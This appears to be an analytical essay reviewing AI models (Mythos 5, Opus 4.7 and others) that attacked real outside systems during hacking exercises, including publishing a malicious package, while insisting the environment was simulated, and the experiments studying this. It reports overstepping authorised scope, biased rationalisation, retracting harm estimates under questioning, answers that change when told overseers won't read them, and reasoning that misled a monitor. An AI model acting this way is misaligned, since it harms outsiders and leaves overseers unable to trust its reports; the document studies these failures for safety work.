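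A model that continues from a summary is something like a new instance briefed by the old one, so the effect of compaction should depend on what the summary contains. If the summary leaves out the earlier arguments for a simulation, the model may reconsider. If it repeats the conclusion as a fact, the model may become more certain. Anthropic doesn't explain why the two compactions had opposite effects. The AISI case shows how a summary can carry a mistaken reading forward. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summary from that run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment.

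They replaced those words with neutral ones and added 16 clarifications stating or implying that the owner of the software project was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then had Mythos 5 continue the task 25 times, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and asked it about the owner after every turn. As the task went on, it answered more often that the owner was simulated, despite the strong evidence in the summary that the owner was real.

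Some of Mythos 5's arguments would be wrong regardless of its initial beliefs. It treated the year 2026 as a sign of a staged environment, but the model came into use in June 2026, so its users' clocks would show that year whether or not the environment was real. In another answer, it noticed that several websites agreed on the date and took this as a sign of an elaborate simulation, although consistent records are, if anything, more likely to be real.

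Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from models' answers about the project's owner, all supporting the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Careless but unbiased reasoning should produce some mistakes in each direction. The finding is a little weaker because the owner was real, so the researchers could more easily have overlooked bad arguments for the true conclusion. Comparable answers about simulated people would show whether the errors then favored the conclusion that those people were real.

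### Who conceded bias?

Anthropic also told the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least part of the criticism in every answer and all of it in 60%. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion and said that the environment was real.

Mythos 5 was much less willing to admit bias. It did so only about 23% of the time when asked just after it had committed to publishing the package, and about 37% of the time when Anthropic gave it the research model's transcript instead. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias in nearly every answer when given transcripts from Mythos 5, the research model and Opus 4.7. However, they were judging reasoning that other models had written, and they might defend their own more strongly.

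Opus 4.7's answer changed with the wording of the question. After it had claimed permission to access the real company's system, Anthropic asked who exactly had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems. The model then conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. The follow-up may have made the model check something it had overlooked, or may just have made the expected answer obvious.

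Anthropic did not report a control that used an unbiased transcript. All three transcripts came from incidents where Anthropic had found something wrong, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may simply be like the apologetic model in the earlier example.

Some evidence suggests that the models weren't just agreeing automatically. In one answer, the research model accepted most of the charge but denied that it had explained away the evidence from the security certificates. Mythos 5.1 also did best when Anthropic asked whether the systems were real, a question that didn't accuse it of anything. It said they were real about 65% of the time on Mythos 5's transcript and 79% on the research model's, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 said so at most 22% of the time. But every transcript in this comparison involved real systems, so a model inclined to answer "real" would have scored just as well.

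The missing control would be easy to build because most of Anthropic's hacking exercises are sealed off from the internet. Researchers could choose runs where a model weighed the evidence fairly and correctly concluded that its target was simulated, then make the same accusation. If Mythos 5.1 admitted bias there too, its admissions would be weak evidence that it can detect its own bias. Mythos 5's 23% needs the same comparison, since a model might reject an accusation either because it is locked in or because it resists leading questions.

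## Mistaken belief or convenient excuse?

A model that attacks a real company while writing that the company is simulated may simply be mistaken. It may also have settled on "simulated" because that reading let it continue its task. Psychologists call the second case motivated reasoning. In 1990 Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning that aims at an accurate conclusion from reasoning that aims at a particular one. Training that rewarded finished tasks could give a model the second kind of aim, and the model need not be lying when it reasons this way. Howe and Carroll (2025) point out in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a chain of thought can accurately record reasoning that was biased from the start.

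A mistaken belief or a convenient excuse can lock a model into one interpretation, but the remedies differ. Better evidence should correct a mistaken belief. If the model is using the interpretation to justify an action, it may respond to that evidence by producing another justification.

### What each explanation predicts

If a mistaken reading causes the action, correcting the reading should stop it. If the model instead adopted the reading to justify the action, it should respond to a correction with a new excuse. The model may also take the action regardless of how it reads the situation. The table shows how three changes to the model's situation could help distinguish these explanations.

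| Change | Mistaken reading | Convenient excuse | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give strong evidence that the target is real | The action stops | The model finds another reason to go on | The action continues |
| Let the model quit without penalty | The reading stays the same | "It's real" becomes easier to accept | The reading stays the same |
| Make success depend on the target being real | The reading stays the same | The model starts to favour "real" | The reading stays the same |

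The first test isn't conclusive, because a model that acts only when it has an excuse will also stop when the evidence leaves it none. It therefore helps to know how much evidence it took to stop the model, what the model did next, and whether its interpretation changed with things that aren't evidence, such as who would see its answer.

### More doubt, same actions

Anthropic tried the first test on Mythos 5 by resampling. The researchers went back to a point in the original transcript, edited what the model saw there, and ran the model again from there. They chose action 58, when the model was exploring the network and had done no harm, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. At each point they added technical details, such as certificate information, that suggested either a real system or a simulated one. The model then took five more turns.

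At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whatever the added details suggested. At action 58, that rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

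Saying that a target might be real is a weak admission, so this result is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. After some of these runs, the researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 17% of cases with signs of reality, 10% with no edits, and 3% with signs of a simulation. These figures combine both points in the transcript and have wide margins of error, so they can't be compared directly with the 88%. But they suggest that the edits changed what the model mentioned more than what it concluded.

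A sincere reader could behave the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edits raised the model's belief that the target was real from 5% to 20%, but the model stops only above 50%. Its actions wouldn't change, even though they depend on that belief. The fault would then be the 50% threshold, which is far too high for an attack that might hit a stranger's computer. Anthropic calls this recklessness and treats it as separate from biased reasoning.

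A much blunter edit did change the model's behavior. The researchers added one line to the latest tool output, describing the machine at the other end as a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The model may have been making a new excuse in those runs, but an honest model with a task to finish would also look for a practice copy of the registry once it learned that the first one was real. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether the model would then have accepted another real service as simulated on poor evidence, which Anthropic doesn't report.

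Shifting excuses appear more clearly in simulated exercises that the company later built. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Since everything in these exercises was simulated, the pattern is suggestive at best.

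### Reminders that wore off

The experiments on the AISI incident seem to contradict the result from the one blunt line. Järviniemi and colleagues varied how many of their 16 clarifications the summary contained. With about four of them, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

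The position of the warnings may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent tool output. The clarifications appeared in a summary, and the model then had up to 50 turns to attack. Anthropic also measured how quickly a warning to Mythos 5 loses its effect. The researchers inserted a user message near points where the model had done something harmful. This message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

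| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it. The company saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

A mistaken view of the task's scope can't fully explain this decline. If the reminder had corrected a mistake, the correction should still have held three turns later, because nothing in those turns gave a reason to doubt it. But in those turns the model carried on with its plan, as if it had already decided that the reminder didn't apply. That record could have weakened the reminder, and so could distance alone. Filling the same three turns with unrelated work would show which matters more.

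Perhaps the model had the right knowledge and values but gave too little weight to anything far back in its context. In that case, repeating the scope before each risky action should work well, which is consistent with the 90% figure. This explanation requires neither a false belief nor an excuse, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept producing arguments that its surroundings were simulated.

Other models also acted against their own answers. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the project's owner was real, just three models clearly contradicted their answers: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

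Depending on the model, 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest look more like neglect than rationalisation, because they contain no stated concern to explain away.

### When the stated reading controls the action

The research model's behaviour depended much more on how it interpreted the situation. In replays from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning, a technique called prefilling.

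| Opening of the model's reasoning | Runs in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| States that the target is real | 100% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| States that the internet is simulated | 0% |

Replacing the real company's name with an invented one also reduced the rate to 0%. These results fit the mistaken-reading explanation well, because the action stopped whenever the model's reasoning began from the right conclusion. The neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the interruption may have had a small effect by itself, but far too small to explain the 100%.

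The researchers prefilled the conclusion in the model's own voice, and a language model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. The experiment shows what the model does once it has a reading, but it can't show why the model usually reached the wrong one. A model that was using the wrong reading as an excuse would also stop if its own reasoning had just ruled that excuse out.

Another experiment kept the evidence the same but told the research model that it could end the task with a command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, and that it would not be penalized if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when it started from the discovery that its target had shut down, and within ten turns 40% of the time when it started from its deliberation about whether the internet was real. Evidently the model was not set on attacking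 someone, and would often end the task honestly when it had the option.

If the model called the internet simulated because it had no other way to continue, being free to quit should have made it easier for the model to accept that the internet was real. This is the excuse explanation's most distinctive prediction. Anthropic reports how often the model quit, but not whether its interpretation of the evidence changed.

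When the researchers replayed the deliberation with only unmistakable signs of a real internet, the model attacked none of its targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. Anthropic argues that a model in this position, driven to finish and unable to quit, is likely to misidentify a real system sooner or later. If so, motivation affects the outcome even when each judgment is sincere, because the model keeps searching until it finds an answer that lets it continue.

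Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so more evidence of that should have made no difference. When the researchers inserted a domain record showing a business several years old, the share of runs in which the model engaged the target went from about 69% to about 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access lowered the share to about 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A firmer note in the user's turn lowered it to zero.

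The interpretation that affected Opus 4.7's behaviour was therefore about permission. A researcher who tested only its belief about reality would have concluded that its beliefs had no effect on its behaviour. Something similar could be true of Mythos 5 at action 67, if it assumed that it was allowed to use anything it could reach. However, the banner and the note are prohibitions as well as evidence, so Opus 4.7 may have obeyed them while still believing that it had permission before it saw them.

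### Answers that depended on the question

Mythos 5's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the internet. When it admitted some chance of real harm, often as a hedge such as "10%", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

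The follow-up question contained no new evidence about the target, but it made the original answer awkward. The result is close to what we would expect if the model were making an excuse and changing its belief to fit its action. An innocent explanation is that the model's first estimate was careless and thinking again improved it. In that case, some of the revised estimates should have been higher than the originals, and it would help to know how many were.

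Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). An honest estimate shouldn't depend on who reads it, but a promise of privacy may also suggest that the questioner expects a confession. The model was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

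### Signs inside the network

If Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation, its activations might contain a trace of that doubt. Anthropic looked for one with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens.

In 234 actions, the model explicitly referred to a simulated environment. For 44 of them (19%), an NLA description indicated that something was real, although the model's surrounding text did not suggest this. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. The template lens gave a similar but weaker result. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared in the lens at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

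The 19% is hard to interpret without a comparison from runs where the internet really was simulated, because rare mistakes can add up over many descriptions. The counts of test awareness in Opus 4.6 are an example. Even an accurate description might reflect only that a payment page looked genuine, not a judgment about the whole environment.

Anthropic also searched for signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. It counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA readings each flagged ten or more tokens. Of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, 103 (4%) met this standard. One description read that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

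The research model provides a slightly better comparison. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. It still continued in 210 of those, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation, while none of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped did. This makes a constant rate of false alarms less likely, but the answers that stopped also contained no argument for continuing that an NLA could describe. Anthropic regards the internal evidence as weak, and it adds little to the behavioural results.

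### Training a model to make excuses

In the incidents, nobody knows exactly what training had taught the models to pursue. Howe and Carroll avoided this problem by choosing the goal themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with RL in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four used everyday choices and rewarded the safer option, the riskier one, the immediate payoff or the later one, depending on the setting.

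The procedure was the same in each setting:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, with its reasoning before its answer.
2. A scoring system picks out the best and worst responses.
3. Training makes responses like the best more likely and responses like the worst less likely.
4. After ten rounds of this, the researchers test the model on new prompts with a "constitution", a set of written principles that ask for the opposite of what training rewarded.

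As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and wrote more reasoning that distorted its principles to fit the trained answer. In one case, the principle was to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate benefit, arguing that the user "may not even need it in a year". Another model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness.

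The most useful comparison is between the models trained to make safe choices and those trained to make risky ones. Each was given principles that opposed its training, and each argued for the option that training had rewarded, so the direction of the bias followed the reward. This comparison closely resembles the third test in the table of predictions, which reverses the model's incentive and checks whether its conclusion also reverses.

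Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and one of them scored 50 examples by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. But both the model and the human could see the constitution, so they may have rated reasoning as motivated partly because it ended in disobedience.

The test prompts also encouraged justification, because in most settings the model had to give the answer it thought correct before working through the principles. When the researchers told the models to follow the principles directly, compliance improved, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once. They also rewarded the unwanted behaviour in every training example, and they don't know what would happen if they rewarded it in only 5%.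 The study shows that RL can produce this kind of reasoning in a small model, but it doesn't show that RL did so in Mythos 5.

Models don't seem to show motivated reasoning everywhere, as they might if they had simply copied it from human writing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning using language models with no assigned persona, and found that the models didn't reproduce the human pattern. However, a political opinion doesn't help a model finish a task, so bias may have had little benefit in these studies.

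### What did the models believe?

Anthropic said in its July account that the models had acted under a false belief. Critics answered that current models often choose to believe whatever view of their situation lets them appear to succeed. In one version of this argument, training pressures a model to finish the task and to write reasoning that looks responsible, and claiming "this is only a simulation" lets it do both. Such reasoning can also mislead a reader of the transcript, as it misled Anthropic's monitor.

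Others replied that the models were simply confused. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, and the research model stopped when it recognised a real company. If confusion was the cause, a trustworthy signal marking real systems should prevent most such attacks. The blunt line that ended Mythos 5's original plan supports this view, but the 16 clarifications that failed to stop it are evidence against that view.

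The investigators moved closer to the critics' view. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. The September assessment called it "biased reasoning". Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but concluded that some of the model's answers can't have been honest reports of its beliefs, because they contradicted each other.

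AISI's view changed too. In August, its researchers couldn't yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, Järviniemi and colleagues thought motivated reasoning was likely. They argue that a lack of ability can't explain Mythos 5's invalid arguments, because these were one-sided and more frequent than those of less capable Claude models.

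This is good evidence of bias but weaker evidence of motive. A model that had sincerely locked into "simulated", perhaps because it had trained in so many simulations, would make errors in the same direction. Reversing the incentive would help here too. Researchers could set a task that counts as complete only if the system is real, such as reporting a fault to a real company. A model with a fixed habit of suspecting simulations would still suspect one, whereas a model that was looking for an excuse would start to find the signs of reality convincing.

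Both sides of the dispute also assume that a model has a definite belief to discover. We usually judge people's beliefs by what they say and do, and we expect the two to agree fairly well. But Mythos 5 would say that the owner of a software project was a real person and then attack the project, and its answers about harm varied with the wording and the supposed audience. Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The resampling tests can be useful even if that question stays open, because they show which changes to the model's situation alter its behavior.

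Even a sincere belief might not excuse what Mythos 5 did. Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, a model may suspect a test but should "behave as if the consequences may be real", as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Mythos 5 put the chance of a real target at 5% and went ahead, though by its own estimate about one in twenty such attacks would hit someone outside the exercise.

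## Training models to keep several readings open

Developers could train a model by rewarding it for keeping a second reading open. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) tends to make a model less likely to do this.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows answers

Suppose a request has two valid readings, and a model's answers follow reading A 60% of the time and reading B 40% of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The table shows the model's average score under three scoring rules, depending on how it divides its answers between the two readings.

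| Scoring rule | Always A | 60% A, 40% B | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A counts as right | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The answer must match what the user meant, and 60% of users mean A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Either answer counts as right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training sets often list a single right answer for each question. If that answer follows reading A, responses that follow reading B lower the score, so reinforcement learning makes them rarer. Scoring responses by what each user meant has the same result. If 60% of users mean A and 40% mean B, a model that answers in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. No other way of giving a single answer scores higher than always answering A, even though it fails everyone who meant B.

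If either of two answers is accepted as correct, the score doesn't depend on how the model divides probability between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that RL then maximises only the total probability of correct responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states that the best solution gives all the probability to a single response, but its proof shows that any division among the correct responses scores equally well.

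A model can still narrow under this rule, because it produces the commoner answer more often and training therefore reinforces that answer more. In a simplified case where training adjusts the model's preference for each answer directly, the adjustment is proportional to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose A starts at 30%, B at 20% and a wrong answer at 50%, so the average reward is 0.5. The adjustment is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, so A gets the larger increase although both are right. If this continues, A's share of the right answers grows from 60% to about 73% when the model is right 95% of the time, and to about 82% when it is right 99% of the time. In a real network the answers share weights, so the exact figures would differ.

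The less common answer becomes rarer without disappearing. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this with an effective number of solutions:

N = exp( − sum of q × ln q )

Here q is the share of correct responses that use each kind of solution. A 60/40 split gives 1.96, or nearly two solutions, while 82/18 gives 1.60 and 99/1 gives 1.06.

Experiments on maths problems have found this kind of narrowing. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scored the variety among a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions before and after GRPO, a common RL method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The score fell on all six problem sets. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 0.59 to 0.38. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with RL could solve only about 85% of the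 problems they could solve before training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies in which the RL-trained model was more accurate with a single attempt, but the original model did better when both had many attempts.

These studies count solutions to problems whose meaning is clear, so they are only indirect evidence about how models handle multiple readings. Narrowing also only strengthens a model's default, which isn't the same as locking the model into one reading.

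### Scoring a list of answers

One remedy is to score several answers together. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason once and then list a fixed number of answers, usually three. The reward is the number of correct answers, and a separate format reward discourages repeats. If the model could list two answers to the 60/40 request, it would receive a reward of 2 for giving both A and B.

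In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and inaccurate confidence lowers the reward:

reward = number correct − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a sample response from the paper, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. Suppose the reference list contains tuberculosis and pneumonia but not bronchitis. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.31, so the reward is 2 − 0.31 = 1.69. This average error is expected to be lowest when each confidence equals the real chance that the answer is correct.

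Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: diagnosing patients, answering factual questions and writing short programs. For diagnosis, they used 25,000 records from DDXPlus, the collection behind MedEinst, where several diagnoses can be acceptable for the same patient. They took the factual questions from HotPotQA and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. The table shows the diagnosis results for the version without confidences. The ordinary RL in the table rewarded one answer at a time.

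| Method | Correct diagnoses per set of three | Accuracy of a single diagnosis | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, asked for three | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
| Ordinary RL, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Ordinary RL, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| RL on lists of three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

For the methods that produce a list, the accuracy column counts only the first diagnosis, which was right less often than a diagnosis given alone. Accuracy fell in the same way when the model trained with ordinary RL had to list three diagnoses, so the cause may be the answer format rather than the new training. The model could also still list alternatives after ordinary RL, since it found more than twice as many correct diagnoses as it had before any RL.

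The difference was larger when the researchers collected 30 diagnoses per patient. Ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four in 30 separate responses from the model trained with ordinary RL. A list is shorter than three separate responses, but getting only one diagnosis takes about 70% more text with a list than with an ordinary response, which is about 400 tokens long.

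With paragraphs missing, the list contained the right answer to 27% of the factual questions, compared with 17% for three separate samples. The number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35, but some of this variety is superficial. The researchers counted two programs as different if their code had a different structure. In their example, which checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits, two of the three programs compare the lengths of the numbers written as text, and the only difference is that one stores the text in variables first.

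In the medical task, the model's confidence in its first diagnosis differed from its accuracy by about one percentage point on average. On the factual questions the difference was 31 points, compared with 13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. This could contribute to lock-in, because it leaves no probability for a reading the model hasn't listed.

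### Rewarding recall and precision

A fixed list of three is unhelpful when a question has only one meaning. Saparina and Lapata, in their 2025 paper, train a model to decide how many readings to list, each with its own answer. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous request it is recall, the number of valid answers found divided by the number that exist.
- For a clear request it is precision, the number of correct answers listed divided by the number listed.

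Suppose a request has three valid readings, and the model lists two of them along with one that it made up. Its recall is 2/3, and leaving out the invented reading wouldn't change that. If the request is clear and the model lists the right answer with two invented ones, its precision is 1/3, whereas the right answer alone would have scored 1. So the model has to learn from the clear requests not to invent readings.

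The reward also determines how sure a model should be before it lists a doubtful reading. Suppose reading A is certainly valid and reading B is valid with probability q. Listing A alone earns ½ if B is valid and 1 if it isn't. Listing both earns 1 if B is valid and ½ if it isn't. Listing both therefore earns more on average when q is above 50%.

But the training data made ambiguity look more common than it was. About 11% of the questions in the original conversational data were ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated these until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, because they were harder and the model needed more practice on them. A model that learned to expect ambiguity in three out of four questions would list too many readings of ordinary ones.

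The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, on conversations about a passage of text and on AMBROSIA's database questions. The training needed only the valid answers, which are easier to collect than written interpretations. For database questions, the software ran each query and compared the results, and for conversations, it measured word overlap. The table compares this training with prompting alone and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

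| Method | Conversations: all readings found | Conversations: precision on clear questions | Databases: all readings found | Databases: precision on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 4 billion parameters | 46% | 41% | 4% | 19% |
| Prompting, 235 billion parameters | 46% | 42% | 18% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 4 billion | 20% | 71% | 59% | 75% |
| RL, 4 billion | 61% | 41% | 74% | 75% |

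RL worked very well on databases, where the small model found all the readings four times as often as a model nearly sixty times its size. On conversations it found more readings but invented as many as before, and well under half of the answers it listed for clear questions were correct. The data had the same three-to-one ratio in both tasks, so the ratio can't be the only cause of the weaker results on conversations. Running a query shows clearly whether it is right, whereas scoring conversational answers by word overlap can give wrong ones partial credit.

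Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing extra readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. That is reasonable if a person will check the list. If a program runs every listed query, or a hurried user picks the wrong one, the result may be worse than with one sensible guess.

The training also carried over to AmbiQT, a set of ambiguous questions about real databases, which the model was not trained on. The model found all the readings for 49% of these questions, compared with 38% for the large prompted model and 9% for the fine-tuned one. So it had learned something more general than AMBROSIA's usual queries, although the two sets share some types of ambiguity.

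### Several responses to each prompt

Developers can also give a model more varied examples to imitate. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* by Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before RL and usually provides one response to each prompt. If 60% of good responses follow reading A and 40% follow reading B, a single example will show only one reading. Four random examples will include both 84% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴ − 0.4⁴).

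Their method, multi-response training, keeps K responses to each prompt and averages the model's error over them. The benefit depends on where the random variation in the training data comes from. With N prompts, the variance of the measured error is

(variance between prompts ÷ N) + (variance between responses to the same prompt ÷ (N × K))

Extra responses reduce only the second term, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance them against new prompts. The best number is

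K = √( (variance between responses ÷ variance between prompts) × (cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a response) )

For a set of programming problems, the first ratio was 1.10. If a new prompt costs ten times as much as another response, the best K is √11, or about 3.3. For a set of dialogues, the ratio was only 0.12, so at the same relative cost the best K is about 1.1 and a second response is hardly worth having.

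Amin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how well the trained model predicted good responses it hadn't seen. Going from one random response per prompt to two lowered the error by 10.1% on the programming problems but by only 1.8% on the dialogues, roughly as the formula suggests. In a separate test with seven models on a set of instructions, the error fell with each increase in K, up to 16.

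Training on the highest-rated responses produced a model whose own responses were rated best but varied least, and it predicted unseen responses worst. Choosing only top-rated examples can therefore make a model's responses less varied before RL begins.

A model trained on more responses has also seen more examples, which could account for some of the improvement. A smaller experiment controlled for this by using four training examples per question in every condition. Four responses to one wording gave an error of 1.622, and four wordings, each with a different response, gave 1.616. Four wordings with nearly identical responses gave a slightly higher error, 1.630. So training on a large set of similar prompts can have much of the effect of multi-response training, provided the responses differ.

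This method should make a model's responses more varied when users ask the same question repeatedly. But it doesn't teach the model to write a list, so each user may still receive a single reading with no sign of another. The experiments also didn't check whether the varied responses reflected different readings of the prompt or different ways of answering the same reading.

### Asking the user

A clarifying question is hard to reward if raters judge each reply by itself, because it contains no answer. It looks better if the score depends on how the conversation turns out, because the score can then reflect both the inconvenience of asking and the risk of guessing wrong.

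Saparina and Lapata mention two recent approaches to this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues (2025) teach models to ask questions by modelling later turns of the conversation. Berant and colleagues (2025) use cooperative self-play to learn a question-asking policy that developers can adjust.

They compared their method with a third method, ACT, which trains a model to ask about ambiguous requests and answer clear ones directly. On the conversational questions, the model's answers were 83.0% similar to the reference answers with their method and 75.1% similar with ACT. But ACT's results came from a different, older model, so the comparison doesn't show that listing readings is better than asking.

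Unlike a list of readings, a clarifying question can bring in new evidence, because the user's reply may reveal a reading that the model would never have listed. However, asking takes up the user's time, and commercial developers have a reason to discourage it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which employees found much more usable.

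### Readings that don't affect the action

A model can also list a reading and then not use it. In Saparina and Lapata's tests, three people judged whether each interpretation supported the answer beside it, and about 90% of their judgments were positive. But on database questions, the model sometimes stated a correct interpretation and then wrote a query that didn't follow it, for example by adding ID fields that nobody had requested. On conversational questions, it sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation, without naming a reading.

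The problem is more serious when a model acts by itself for a long time. After Mythos 5's attempted attack on a real software project, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would attack outsiders. Most models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Models often called the services real in one part of a run and simulated in another. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of its runs. Writing down both readings is evidently not enough if the model then acts as though only the convenient one mattered.

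### Biased reasoning in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's September assessment includes some evidence on whether training can make a model's reasoning less one-sided. The company built 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a rule or a sign that the situation is real. In one, the model could finish an exercise by publishing a malicious package. Each model went through every scenario five times, and another model scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. In one severe case, a model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

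Most Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 had mean scores of about 4.5 to 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The improvement wasn't steady, since Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, had already reached about 2.4. Opus 5's score also fell during RL training, from about 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning during these runs, so the decline was a side effect of other changes.

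The choice of scenarios may exaggerate the progress. Anthropic built them to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models. If it kept scenarios that older models failed, newer models would tend to do better on them even if they hadn't improved in general.

Anthropic also tested a possible cause of the decline: alignment environments, which are training tasks meant to teach a model its limits. In one kind, developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its RL training, continued training it with a wider set of these environments, and then ran the same 12 scenarios.

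| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce biased reasoning, because both finished versions started from the same copy. Ordinary training lowered the mean by 1.1 points, and training with the extra environments lowered it by 2.4. However, when Anthropic removed the early alignment environments from the released version's training, it also added a penalty for needless questions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other version had that penalty. If it didn't, some of the gap could come from the penalty, since penalizing questions gives a model an incentive to settle doubts by itself.

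Anthropic had left out the early environments partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behaviour.

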